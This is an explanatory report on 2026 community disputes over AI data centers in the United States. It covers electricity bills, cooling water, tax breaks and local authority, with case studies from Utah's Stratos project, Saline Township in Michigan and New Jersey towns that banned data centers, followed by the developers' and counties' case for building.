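# Electricity, Water and Utility-Bill Disputes over AI Data Centers in American Communities, 2026

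## How data centers use power and water, and who decides whether they are built

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run AI models. Technology companies and developers are building them across the United States, and in 2026 residents of towns and counties in every region organized to stop them. Residents complain mostly about power bills, water and tax breaks. Developers and the local officials who side with them answer that a data center brings jobs and tax revenue, and that a big new customer can lower everybody's bill by sharing the cost of the grid. Others would allow data centers if the companies pay every cost they cause.

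Who is right in these disputes depends a good deal on how Americans pay for electricity and on what each public body has the power to reject.

### A large customer that arrives quickly

A rack of AI servers, about the size of a wardrobe, draws around 60 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack of ordinary servers. A hyperscale data center (a very large one, usually serving one of the biggest technology companies) holds enough racks to draw 100 megawatts or more. Megawatts measure the rate of electricity use, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt. EPRI, a research institute funded by the utility industry, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that one gigawatt is roughly what 800,000 average homes draw, so a developer who requests a gigawatt for a single site is requesting as much power as a large city uses.

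Towns take generations to grow to that size. A few factories, such as aluminum smelters, also draw hundreds of megawatts, but companies seldom build many at once. A data center can start up within a few years, while power plants, transmission lines and substations often take many years to plan and build. EPRI considers this mismatch in timing, more than the total amount of power, the main difficulty for the grid.

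Demand from a data center is also flatter than a town's. Households use more electricity in the evening and on hot afternoons and little at night, while servers run around the clock. People often call data center demand "nearly constant", which is fair in comparison with a town's, but data centers don't draw their maximum power all the time. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put average use at around 50% of the grid connection that data centers request, because owners reserve room for backup equipment and maintenance, though they add that this figure is not well documented. They also assume that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability when training a model, but at only about 20% in 2030 when answering users' requests. At 50% average use, a "one-gigawatt" campus would use as much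 electricity as roughly 400,000 homes, but utilities would still have to plan for the most it might draw.

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity; other estimates are near 4.5%. The Berkeley group projects a share of 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%, while EPRI projects 9 to 17%. Berkeley starts from shipments of servers and chips and multiplies by the power each one draws. EPRI starts from construction projects. Its low case includes most of those under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and its high case includes all of both plus 30% of those in early planning. It is mildly reassuring that such different methods give similar results, but both depend on what companies currently intend to buy and build, and EPRI's new figures are about 60% above the ones it published in 2024.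 AI accounts for only 15 to 25% of data centers' electricity use, but its share is rising fast.

Data centers are spread unevenly across the country, so national percentages understate their share of electricity use in some states. They already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects that share to reach 41 to 59% by 2030. Up to seven other states, including Indiana, Arizona and Oregon, could pass 20%. Data centers accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

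### What a household power bill pays for

The average residential electricity bill in New Jersey was $150 in 2025. *Electricity Prices in New Jersey*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, attributes 49% of a bill there (about $74) to generation, 24% (about $36) to transmission, 22% (about $33) to distribution and 5% (about $7) to everything else. The split varies by state. A new data center can raise or lower each part of the bill in different ways.

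A bill usually combines the two components of generation. One is energy, the electricity itself. Grid operators call on the cheapest power plants first, so a large new customer makes them use more expensive ones, which raises the wholesale price (what utilities pay generators) for everyone. Within a few years, companies may build new plants that bring the price back down, possibly below where it started.

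The other component is capacity, a payment to power plants for being available in a future year whether or not they run. PJM, the operator of the largest US power grid, covering 13 states and Washington, DC, buys capacity at auction. A forecast of heavy demand can raise the auction price before new data centers start operating, and Rhodium Group, a research firm, says proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM this way. *FERC and PJM Issues*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, describes capacity as "a historically small but soon-to-be-large part of customer bills". A data center can reduce this effect if it has its own generators or batteries and draws less from the grid when supply is tightest. Much of the Southeast and West has no capacity auction. Utilities there own most of their plants and recover the cost through rates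 that state regulators approve.

Large data centers connect to the high-voltage lines, known as transmission. In its newsletter *February 2026 Residential Connect* (2026), the Pennsylvania utility PPL Electric Utilities told households that data centers pay for upgrades needed only for them and carry a bigger share of the common costs, so the transmission part of a home bill should fall. The company's forecast will come true only if data centers pay in more than the shared new lines cost, and the rules for sharing those costs are in dispute. On June 18 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, opened an inquiry into whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026).

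Distribution covers the local poles and wires. Utilities now spend more on it than on either transmission or power production, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, mainly because old equipment needs replacing. Large data centers mostly bypass these wires, so they do little to directly raise or lower distribution costs.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) point out in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that retail prices at least partly follow average costs, because so much of the power system is fixed equipment that customers pay for however much they use. New demand therefore lowers the average price if it costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than the current average, and raises the price if it costs more.

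Suppose a hypothetical utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center then buys 2 billion more. If the utility can serve it with $100 million a year of new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.2 cents. If the new equipment costs $400 million a year, it rises to about 11.7 cents. The break-even point is $200 million. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is more likely to fall where the grid has spare capacity and to rise where plants and lines are scarce. Watten and colleagues caution that supply constraints could reverse the price-lowering effect.

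An average also doesn't show who pays it. Regulators divide a utility's costs among households, shops and industry. If they assign too little to data centers, other customers pay costs that data centers caused, which is called a cost shift. The same thing happens if a utility builds for a data center that opens late, never opens or uses less power than promised. The usual safeguard is a large-load tariff, which sets prices and contract terms only for very large customers.

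### Why cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Fans cool ordinary servers, but densely packed AI chips increasingly need liquid in pipes or plates right against them. Either way, the heat then has to leave the building, and this last step uses most of the water.

Many data centers use evaporative cooling. Warm water runs through a tower or over wet pads, and the part that evaporates carries off heat. This saves electricity, but the operator has to replace the water that evaporates, and also regularly drain some of the rest because minerals build up in it. The alternative is dry cooling, in which fans blow outside air across a sealed coil, like the radiator in a car, sometimes with help from refrigeration. Dry cooling uses very little water but more electricity, especially on hot days, so keeping a promise to save water can increase a data center's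 demand for power, and vice versa.

Developers often use the phrase "closed loop" at public meetings, and it can mislead. The loop that cools the chips may be sealed while a tower outside still evaporates water to cool that loop.

People also confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, aquifer or city main, and consumption is the part that does not come back, mostly because it evaporates. A town with a small aquifer may care most about the hottest week of the year, when evaporative cooling, lawns and farms all need the most water. Many power plants also use water for cooling, often in a different river basin from the data center they supply.

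### Who decides what

No single body weighs a whole project. The table gives the usual division of authority, though states differ.

| Who | What they decide | What lies outside their reach |
|---|---|---|
| City councils and county boards | Zoning, building conditions, local tax deals | Wholesale power prices and most retail rates |
| Water utilities and state water offices | Connections and water prices; in many states, permits or rights to pump and divert | Zoning and power |
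| State utility commissions | What each class of customer pays; in many states, approval of new plants and lines | Wholesale market prices; land use |
| Grid operators such as PJM | Running the wholesale market and capacity auction; planning regional transmission | How costs reach households rather than businesses |
| State legislatures and governors | State tax exemptions, moratoriums, how much authority local governments have | Interstate wholesale rates |
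| FERC | Rules for wholesale markets and interstate transmission charges | Zoning and retail rates |

*Electricity Costs Explained* (2026), a guide to bills in Ohio, shows how authority over one bill can be divided. FERC approves the formulas behind the generation and transmission charges, the state commission approves the distribution charge, and some of the transmission spending comes from local projects that the utilities choose themselves. The DC Public Service Commission does not set the price of supply, according to its *Understanding Your Electric Bill*. PJM works only in the wholesale market. Industrial Info Resources, a market-research firm, notes that utilities and state commissions determine how much of a wholesale increase each class of customer pays. Most city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives set their own rates.

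Arguments about power bills often break out at zoning hearings, partly because residents can attend them and the county board can refuse the rezoning. The board cannot set a data center's electricity rate. A refusal only partly protects residents from higher bills, because a data center two counties or two states away adds to demand in the same capacity auction.

States can also take the decision away from local governments. Salon's *AI data centers are taking over. These Americans are fighting back* reported that a state-created body in Utah, the Military Installation Development Authority, oversees a very large project called Stratos, and that the county where it would be built has no jurisdiction over the project.

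### What Americans tell pollsters

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18 and asked whether they would favor or oppose a data center in their area to support AI technology. 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also reports the reasons people gave when Gallup asked a web panel an open question in April. Half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned economic harm, a category that includes the general cost of living as well as higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

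Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, asked registered voters whether they blamed each of about a dozen possible causes of rising electricity prices a lot, a little or not at all. In August 2025, 28% blamed the construction of new data centers a lot. When Heatmap asked again on May 15 to 28, 2026, more than half did, putting data centers at the top of the list, according to its *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. The share had roughly doubled among voters in every party.

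Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026) reports a lower figure from a narrower question. In a survey conducted March 16 to 22, three quarters of adults said their home energy costs had risen in recent years. Of those, 43%, or about a third of all adults, called data centers' growing energy use a major reason. A larger share of the same group, 64%, named utilities' wish to make more money, and 26% were not sure about data centers.

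It is less clear that bills drive the opposition. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, argues from its polling that people care more about how a data center might affect life in their community than about bills. Gallup's numbers are consistent with this. People who worry about energy supply and cost were only slightly more opposed than people who don't (73% versus 65%), while the gap was much larger for worry about the environment (78% versus 52%). But the Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, found that voters became more supportive after hearing about policies such as a White House pledge under which technology companies promise to pay for their own grid connections, Heatmap reported. Both findings could be true, because a promise about bills can win over some voters without addressing the objections of the rest.

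Later polls put local opposition between 50 and 75%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed to new data centers in their area between June 16 and July 19, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. TechRadar reported a mid-August Heatmap poll in which 75% of registered voters opposed a data center nearby. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in October, found half opposed to one within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Rasmussen Reports published *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* in late November. The samples and wordings differ too much to treat these results as a single trend, but each pollster that repeated its own question found opposition rising.

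Much of the public opinion about data centers comes from people who have not knowingly lived near one. Fortune (2026) reported on June 22 that only 8% of Americans knew for sure that they had a data center near home, although about 38% live within five miles of one. National news outlets were covering the local fights by the spring of 2026 and continued into the summer. On June 12, Salon described fights in New Jersey council chambers, a Michigan farm town and the Utah state capitol.

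## The residents' case, in Utah, Michigan and New Jersey

Residents who fight a data center usually argue that they will bear the burden through their power bills, water and taxes, while the profits go to companies based elsewhere. Many add that officials had largely decided before anyone told the public. Salon's June 12 report covered these arguments in Box Elder County, Utah; Saline Township, Michigan; and a group of New Jersey towns.

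For its claims about bills, Salon relies on a study by Jeremiah Johnson, an environmental researcher at North Carolina State University. The study forecasts that new data centers could raise energy prices by up to 29% nationally by 2030, and by almost 60% in areas such as northern Virginia. The three disputes were mostly about water, taxes and secrecy, and those complaints are more specific to each place.

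### Utah: a 9-gigawatt plan beside a shrinking lake

In April 2026, Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor from the television show *Shark Tank*, announced plans for the largest data center in the United States in Hansel Valley, a remote part of Box Elder County, Utah, near the Great Salt Lake. The first plan for the project, called Stratos, covered 40,000 acres and required 9 gigawatts of power, more than double what the whole state uses, according to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*. A natural gas plant on the site, separate from Utah's grid, would supply the power, so power bills were a smaller part of the argument here than elsewhere. Salon doubted, however, that the plant could meet all of the project's needs.

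O'Leary's partner in the state government was the Military Installation Development Authority, or MIDA. Utah's legislature created it in 2007, after the federal government nearly closed Hill Air Force Base, to develop land in ways that would also benefit the military. The governor and top lawmakers appoint its board, and most of the members are real estate developers. Inside its project areas, MIDA has the powers of a city government, including the power to borrow, tax, grant tax breaks and decide how land is used. Its earlier projects include a defense contractor's campus next to the base, but also a ski lodge and a golf and equestrian center. A MIDA official told the county that Stratos would bring in money to replace aging infrastructure at Hill, though the project had no confirmed customers for its servers.

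Nearly everyone who discussed MIDA with New Lines Magazine brought up "sweetheart deals". On May 1 five companies and individuals with business before the agency gave $135,000 to the political action committee of its chairman, Stuart Adams, who was also president of the state senate. Activists searching property records found that the speaker of the Utah House had recently bought thousands of acres near the site. Both facts came out within weeks of a decision that residents already considered rushed, but neither proves that anyone traded a favor over Stratos.

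The county commissioners had one vote, on whether to create the project area, which would end their jurisdiction and give MIDA control of the land. An inch-long notice in the local paper announced the vote. About 80 people came to the meeting on April 27, where the commissioners took no public comment and postponed the decision for a week. On May 4, hundreds came to a gymnasium at the county fairground. The commissioners again refused to take comments, and the crowd shouted them down. The commissioners then left the room and approved the project area 3–0 by video.

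Brenna Williams, a retired econometrician and a Republican from nearby Brigham City, objected mainly to the tax terms. The energy tax would be 0.5% instead of 6%, a cut of about 92%, though New Lines Magazine calls it an 80% discount. Property tax would be under 1%, and the developers would get back the tax on personal property, which includes the servers. Box Elder County had raised property taxes on its many retirees a few years earlier to support schools, and Williams asked why "a bunch of podunk retired people" should have to support billionaires. Her argument is weaker if the developers would have gone elsewhere without the discounts, because the county would then have collected little tax from the dry rangeland.

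Concern about water drew in many more people. The Great Salt Lake had lost 73% of its water by 2023, according to scientists at Brigham Young University, and the exposed lake bed can give off toxic dust. Governor Spencer Cox had asked Utahns to water their lawns less and take shorter showers, and twice within a year invited them to fast and pray for rain. Then a report circulated that Stratos could use up to 50,000 acre-feet of water a year, or about 16 billion gallons. "They tell us to stop watering our lawns," said Alan Williams, Brenna's husband. Odell Rinderknecht, who runs cattle a few miles from the site, feared that pumping would dry up the spring his valley depends on.

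Nearby landowners already faced limits on their water use. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Residents worry proposed Box Elder County data center could transform* describes a family company, Mineral Resources International, that draws brine from the lake and has agreed to take less when the lake is low. The company expected to be able to use only 30% of its 125 acre-feet in 2027. Bruce Anderson, its chief executive, said this was why the family worried about a newcomer seeking "huge, huge quantities of water rights".

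Ben Abbott, an ecologist at Brigham Young University who campaigns to save the lake, doesn't oppose data centers in general. He told New Lines Magazine that fears about their water use are largely overblown, and that the 35 already in Utah use a fraction of a percent of the state's water. But he considered Stratos a different case because of its size.

Thousands of Utahns paid a $15 fee to object to the transfer of water rights to the project, and the developers withdrew an application for water at the Salt Wells, an area of springs near the site. The morning after the vote, Brenna Williams went to the county clerk to request a referendum. About 200 people joined the group that formed around her and divided up the research on water law and referendum rules. Protesters rallied at the state capitol on May 23. The county then rejected the referendum application, and the group appealed. In June,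 a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and five anonymous residents sued the officials who had approved the plan (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*).

The protests changed the plan. Adams, who faced a difficult primary, asked O'Leary in an open letter to shrink the project by 75%. O'Leary refused at first, but Sandor (2026) reported in *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint* that on June 4 he agreed to cut the site to 20,000 acres, with buildings on about 10,000 of them. He admitted that he had "screwed up" the announcement. Williams called the concession "performance art", because O'Leary had said days earlier that he might build on only 10,000 acres anyway. The plan the developers filed in October partly supports her. It includes 7.5 gigawatts of generation, so the land fell by half but the power by only a sixth.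 Cox had told reporters in the spring that 9 gigawatts of gas power was "never going to happen".

On June 10 the county commissioners adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, but exempted the Stratos project, according to KSL's *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*. Later that month Republican primary voters removed two of the three commissioners, and Adams also lost. By August Cox was calling for changes to MIDA, including a bigger role for his own office, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says* (2026).

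On Fox News, O'Leary had meanwhile accused local activists of being paid agents of the Chinese Communist Party. In an NBC interview he accused Caroline Gleich, a professional skier and the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in 2024, of taking money from foreign interests. Gleich told Salon that no foreign-run organization had ever paid her for her activism. Asked whether anyone had paid her to file the referendum, Williams replied that the only paid foreigner involved was O'Leary. Several Utahns sued O'Leary and Fox News in July over the accusation, The Salt Lake Tribune reported. The people New Lines Magazine met at the protests included Republican retirees, progressive politicians and a longtime member of a far-right militia, so it seems unlikely that a foreign government had brought them together.

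### Where Stratos stands in December 2026

Stratos remains unbuilt, but nobody has stopped it. The Utah Division of Water Rights will make the next decision. On October 15 the developers applied to use a ranch's irrigation water for the project, and their nearly 200 pages of documents gave the public its most detailed view of the plans so far, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. The documents describe 11 clusters of data center buildings and 15 gas-fired units of 500 megawatts each. They put water consumption, including the power plant's, at about 987 acre-feet a year. That is roughly a fiftieth of the figure that alarmed people in the spring, but about 26 times what Mineral Resources International expected to be able to use next year.

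Abbott doubts that the project could generate that much power with so little water. He told KSL that it would need a ratio of power to water 10 to 100 times better than today's best plants achieve, even with reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. The documents also mention combined-cycle plants, which add a steam turbine that runs on waste heat, but he knows of none anywhere that generate that much power with so little water.

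Five environmental groups filed a formal protest on December 1, the last day for objections. They argue that the water is connected underground to the Great Salt Lake and that the project would divert 1,712 acre-feet a year. Paul Palandjian, chief executive of O'Leary Digital, responded in KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* that 1,712 acre-feet is the most the ranch may divert now. He said the project would consume less water than the land does today, a pipeline would carry the unused water closer to the lake, and the company would publish its meter readings every year. Those readings would show how much water the project takes, but only after it is built.

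On December 2 the commissioners replaced the expiring moratorium with a permanent rule. It limits data centers in the unincorporated parts of the county to less than 10 megawatts of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water consumption a year. Stratos, at 750 times the power limit and about 100 times the water limit, is exempt. Commissioner Lee Perry, one of the two who lost their seats, said in KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* that he wished the county had passed such a law years ago. Much of the county had no zoning in the spring, which he said left the commissioners with little ability to block the plan.

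### Michigan: a township that voted no

Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, had the vote that residents of Box Elder County wanted. On September 10, 2025, its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire department wasn't prepared for it. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued two days later. Related Digital belongs to Related Companies, a real estate firm that reports more than $60 billion of development and acquisitions.

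The lawsuit accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which occurs when "a community unreasonably excludes a legitimate land use", according to the complaint quoted in Planet Detroit (2025). In Michigan, a local government may not completely ban a lawful and economically viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for it. Zink had argued that the demand was regional and that nobody needed a data center in Saline Township itself. The Sun Times News reported that David Landry, one of the township's attorneys, told residents this argument would probably not help because need in the surrounding area also counts, and a court might take that area to mean all of Washtenaw County. The developer also pointed out that high-voltage lines with enough unused capacity already crossed the property.

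Saline Township was particularly vulnerable because it was made up of farms and houses and had no industrial land. It could not say that a data center belonged in its industrial zone, so it seemed to be excluding the whole industry. The other municipal attorney, Fred Lucas, also warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages, and that a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. He called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible". For Saline Township's 2,277 residents, $50 million would be about $22,000 each.

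The board settled within weeks, over the objection of Supervisor Jim Marion. The consent judgment, an agreement that a court enforces as its own order, went on file on October 15. Planet Detroit lists its main terms:

- Related Digital pays $8 million for fire services, $4 million for a farmland trust and $2 million for a community fund.
- The data center may not use water for cooling, and it has its own well and waste treatment.
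- Noise may not exceed 55 decibels.
- The developer may not expand the facility, and it sets up a fund to pay for dismantling it.
- About 200 acres of the site stay as farmland, open space and wetlands.

The company also agreed to repair neighbors' wells if its operations dry them up, WEMU reported in *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). A neighbor whose well fails might still have to argue about the cause.

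Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would have gotten none of these protections if it had lost in court. Tim Bruneau, a resident who wanted the board to fight, thought the payments were "probably a joke" to a company of that size. He also feared higher power bills, and saw that one of the concessions, cooling without evaporation, could raise them further because it takes more electricity.

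The project then grew. Salon described a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle on 250 acres, drawing 1.4 gigawatts, enough to power the city of San Diego. By July 2026 the companies valued it at $43 billion. The settlement also required the township to grant a 50% tax abatement for 12 years, and Oracle asked the township to apply it to the full $43 billion, which would have been worth $147 million a year. The board replied that it had made the deal when the project was valued at $4.8 billion, and on July 14 it approved the abatement on that amount. This reduced the tax break to less than $20 million a year, according to Gardner (2026), in *Massive data center wins local tax break*.

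The board handled this well, given how little freedom it had. But if the value of the break shrinks in proportion to the valuation, it comes to about $16 million a year, which is more than the settlement's one-time payment of $14 million. The township, the schools and other local bodies share that loss, though they still collect the other half of the tax. Related Digital had predicted $8 million a year for area schools and at least $1.6 million for the township. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reported that the board also added a clause letting local governments demand the money back if the company breaks certain promises.

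Residents spoke against the tax break for nearly two hours on the night of the vote. Tom Hammond, by then the township supervisor, had told them beforehand that denying the tax break to stop the development would violate the court order. In August, one resident and her attorney argued to the State Tax Commission that the township had skipped required steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026). Construction had begun in June. In September, Oracle said it would pay its own electricity costs, add battery storage and fill its sealed cooling system only once, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

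### New Jersey: bans, and a $300 million lawsuit

Monroe Township in southern New Jersey had already listed data centers among the permitted uses in its plan for a 159-acre redevelopment area along the Black Horse Pike highway, and Hexa Builders was working on a property there. Residents objected at a planning board meeting. On January 28, the township council considered a request to study the question again.

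Kayleigh Henry, the 20-year-old ecology director of a nonprofit called Climate Revolution Action Network, helped organize the campaign that followed. Henry told Salon that more than 100 people came to every meeting she attended. She had taught herself local zoning and planning so she could bring the council a specific measure to adopt. On April 22 the council passed two ordinances. A Monroe official explained in South Jersey Media's *Data centers on the mayoral agenda* that one removed data centers from the permitted uses in the Hexa area and the other banned them throughout the township.

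The campaigners talked mostly about the place itself. Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, New Jersey Bans AI Data Centers* (2026) includes a statement thanking people for speaking up for "their farms, their lakes, their open spaces" and for the Pinelands, a protected forest region that covers part of the township. Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) also cites public health, safety and welfare and the character of residential neighborhoods. The council had to argue on these grounds, whatever had motivated the people in the room, because a township's power to ban a building comes from land-use law.

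Hexa sued on June 5. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wants $300 million, and that Monroe had denied its application to build a warehouse and a data center of 1 million square feet. The complaint has twenty counts, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, and a developer sued a second New Jersey township over a ban within the same month. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026) reported that Monroe had moved the case to federal court and asked in late July for its dismissal, while Hexa had tried to send it back to state court. Monroe's residents have their ban, but a court could still make it very expensive, a risk Saline Township decided not to take.

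Millville, also in southern New Jersey, banned data centers on May 19. *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history* (Carmona, 2026) described a proposed 2.6-million-square-foot complex that would have drawn 1.4 gigawatts, as much as the one in Saline Township. The victory was probably smaller than that, because city officials told WOBM that no one had ever submitted a plan. A company called A1 Data had been pitching a 66-acre project and had a speculative website, and Millville's mayor called the ordinance proactive. A ban at that stage carries little risk for a city, since no developer has spent much money or filed an application that it could sue over.

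Andover Township also passed restrictions with guidance from Henry's organization, according to Salon. Other towns quickly copied the idea. Jackson Township voted 4–1 for a ban in August, becoming the 38th municipality in the state to adopt one, according to Insider NJ's *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers*.

### Complaints about costs and complaints about consent

Studies and records can confirm or refute much of what these residents say about bills, water and taxes. A meter can show whether Stratos uses 987 acre-feet of water or many times that, and Saline Township's accounts will show what the abatement costs. The residents may be wrong on some of these points. If the developers' water figure is correct, the figure that led so many Utahns to join the opposition was about fifty times too high.

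Better evidence of this kind wouldn't answer the people who object to how officials decided. The developers filed their 987 figure more than five months after the county vote. In May residents had no detailed plan or impact study to look at, which is partly why a number like 50,000 could spread. The commissioners also complained about the hurry. Their chairman, Tyler Vincent, said at the April meeting that "we're brought this in the last hour". But *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* (Carlisle, 2026) reports that a MIDA employee had emailed the commissioners on March 26, and that they had two meetings about Stratos before the public heard of it. Cox defended the speed at the time, saying it was false that taking time makes things better or safer, but by June he was calling the handling of the project "not good".

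In Saline Township the complaint is more about who had the final say than about secrecy. The elected board rejected the data center and then lost the power to enforce that decision, a grievance that would remain even if the project never raised anyone's bill. The board met its lawyers in closed session for more than two hours, as public bodies often do when discussing lawsuits, then reopened the meeting, heard the terms explained and voted, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, alleged that the township never voted in public to settle, which would violate Michigan's Open Meetings Act. A judge refused to let her intervene in the case, Planet Detroit reported, and she and other residents filed a separate complaint. In January 2026 a zoning vote blocked a referendum on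 the project. "Just shrug, shut up, and take it?" Haushalter asked officials at the meeting, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026).

Some of their neighbors would question whose consent should count. Tim Douglas farms a few miles from the Stratos site and would be affected by any change it made to the water, but he told New Lines Magazine that he feared a successful referendum more, because other people could then tell him what to do with his own land. The largest private owner selling to Stratos holds 16,000 acres that can support only one cow per 150 acres. Landowners were also among the plaintiffs in Saline Township. Hexa could fairly say that Monroe listed data centers as a permitted use and changed the rules after crowds came to the meetings.

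A fair hearing doesn't lower anyone's costs, either. Monroe's residents got the kind of hearing that people in Box Elder County wanted, but they are still exposed to PJM's capacity prices.

The remedies also differ. A large-load tariff or a cap on water use can limit what residents pay, while complaints about consent call for earlier notice, public hearings or a local veto. Box Elder County has now partly addressed the complaints about consent by requiring developers to go to the planning commission before the county commissioners and by zoning the previously unzoned land. But MIDA still controls land use inside its own project areas, and only the state can change that. The bigger role Cox wants for the governor's office would add a check on the agency without giving the people of Hansel Valley a vote.

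## The case for building

Technology companies, developers, many utilities, building-trades unions, county boards that need revenue and the federal government all want data centers built, though for different reasons. Utilities and technology companies often dispute the harm, saying that a large customer can hold down everyone's bill and that newer cooling systems need little water. County boards and unions talk more about the tax revenue and construction work a town gets in return. Federal officials and some investors add that delay would help China. Even if they are right, they are asking residents to put up with higher bills and water use for the country's sake, which doesn't answer the residents' complaints.

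### A steady customer and a dry cooling system

A utility has to build enough plants and lines for its busiest hour, and much of that equipment sits idle at night. A town and a data center might each draw 100 megawatts at most, with the town averaging 50 and the data center 80. If both pay the same charge per kilowatt-hour for the equipment, the data center contributes 60% more than the town toward the same amount of capacity. PPL Electric uses similar reasoning in forecasting lower transmission charges for households.

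The advantage depends on how much of its connection a data center uses. If the data center in this example used 50%, the average that the Berkeley researchers estimated, it would contribute no more than the town.

The argument is strongest where transmission lines already exist. The real estate firm JLL is marketing a campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, that would start with 365 megawatts. Matt Gallagher of JLL said in Commercial Property Executive's *180-Acre Data Center Campus Approved Near Richmond* that the campus needs no new transmission lines because two suitable ones already run beside it. The power plants to supply the campus are a separate cost.

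On water, companies suggest that residents are objecting to an outdated technology. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design, already used in Wisconsin and Georgia, that recirculates its cooling liquid and needs no drinking water for cooling. But Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) describes evaporative cooling as especially common in newer, larger data centers, so a town can't assume that a new one will cool without water and needs to know what its own developer will install. Saline Township got a ban on using water for cooling written into its court settlement, which protects residents far more than a general statement about the industry.

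### Property tax, and the vote in Powhatan County

Some counties have revenue figures that support the tax argument. Prince William County in northern Virginia collected $465.9 million from data centers for tax year 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). Nearly half came from a tax on the computers inside the data centers. The county had raised that tax from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100 of value, but the higher rate explains only about $24 million of the $172 million increase. Most of the rest came from new buildings and equipment. Few places can expect this much revenue, since Prince William has 55 completed data centers.

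One company can matter a great deal in a smaller place. Microsoft says in *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026) that it paid $26.4 million in property taxes in central Washington in 2024, or 14.8% of all property taxes in Douglas and Grant counties. It also points to Quincy, a farm town in the area where it has built since 2008. Quincy has a new medical center and a renovated high school, and its poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. The tax payments are a matter of record, but Microsoft doesn't separate its own effect on poverty from that of other changes over those ten years.

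Powhatan County shows how this argument can persuade a board. Homes make up just over 93% of the county's property value, and the supervisors want commercial property to supply 15% of revenue. In October 2024 they voted 3–2, against the planning commission's advice, to let Province Group, a California developer, build a data center campus on about 120 acres. A study by Mangum Economics projected 165 direct jobs and $17 million a year in county taxes by 2034, according to Virginia Business' *Powhatan green-lights $2.7B data center campus* (2024). Supervisor Mark Kinney, who voted no, pointed out that the $17 million assumed three finished buildings "packed to capacity with servers", and the project had no tenant. Province's chief executive, Mark Kerslake, said tenants wouldn't talk to a developer without zoning.

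A year later Newport Equities, an affiliate of Province, asked to add 61.8 acres. Powhatan County's *Public Hearing Notice* (2025) set the planning commission's hearing for October 7. The commission recommended denial because the developer had not offered to contribute to the county's water and sewer system. The developer then made that offer, county staff switched to recommending approval, and the board unanimously approved the request on October 27.

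Powhatan County's *Powhatan Board Approves Rezoning for Data Center Development on Page Road* (2025) describes a $3 billion campus of 2 million square feet that would add about $10 million a year in property tax. That is well below the $17 million Mangum had projected for the first 120 acres alone, though the two estimates may not count the same taxes. Supervisors also liked that a data center brings little traffic. Chairman Bill Donati Jr. said the site "has very limited impacts with profound tax revenue". Kinney, by then the vice chairman, called the project "a phenomenal addition to Powhatan". The project still had no named tenant, so his 2024 warning applied to it too.

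In return, the developer accepted these conditions:

- It keeps buildings back from the property line and leaves natural buffers there.
- It pays for traffic improvements on Anderson Highway.
- It signs a utility agreement with the county and funds the water and sewer works that the campus needs, on and off the site.

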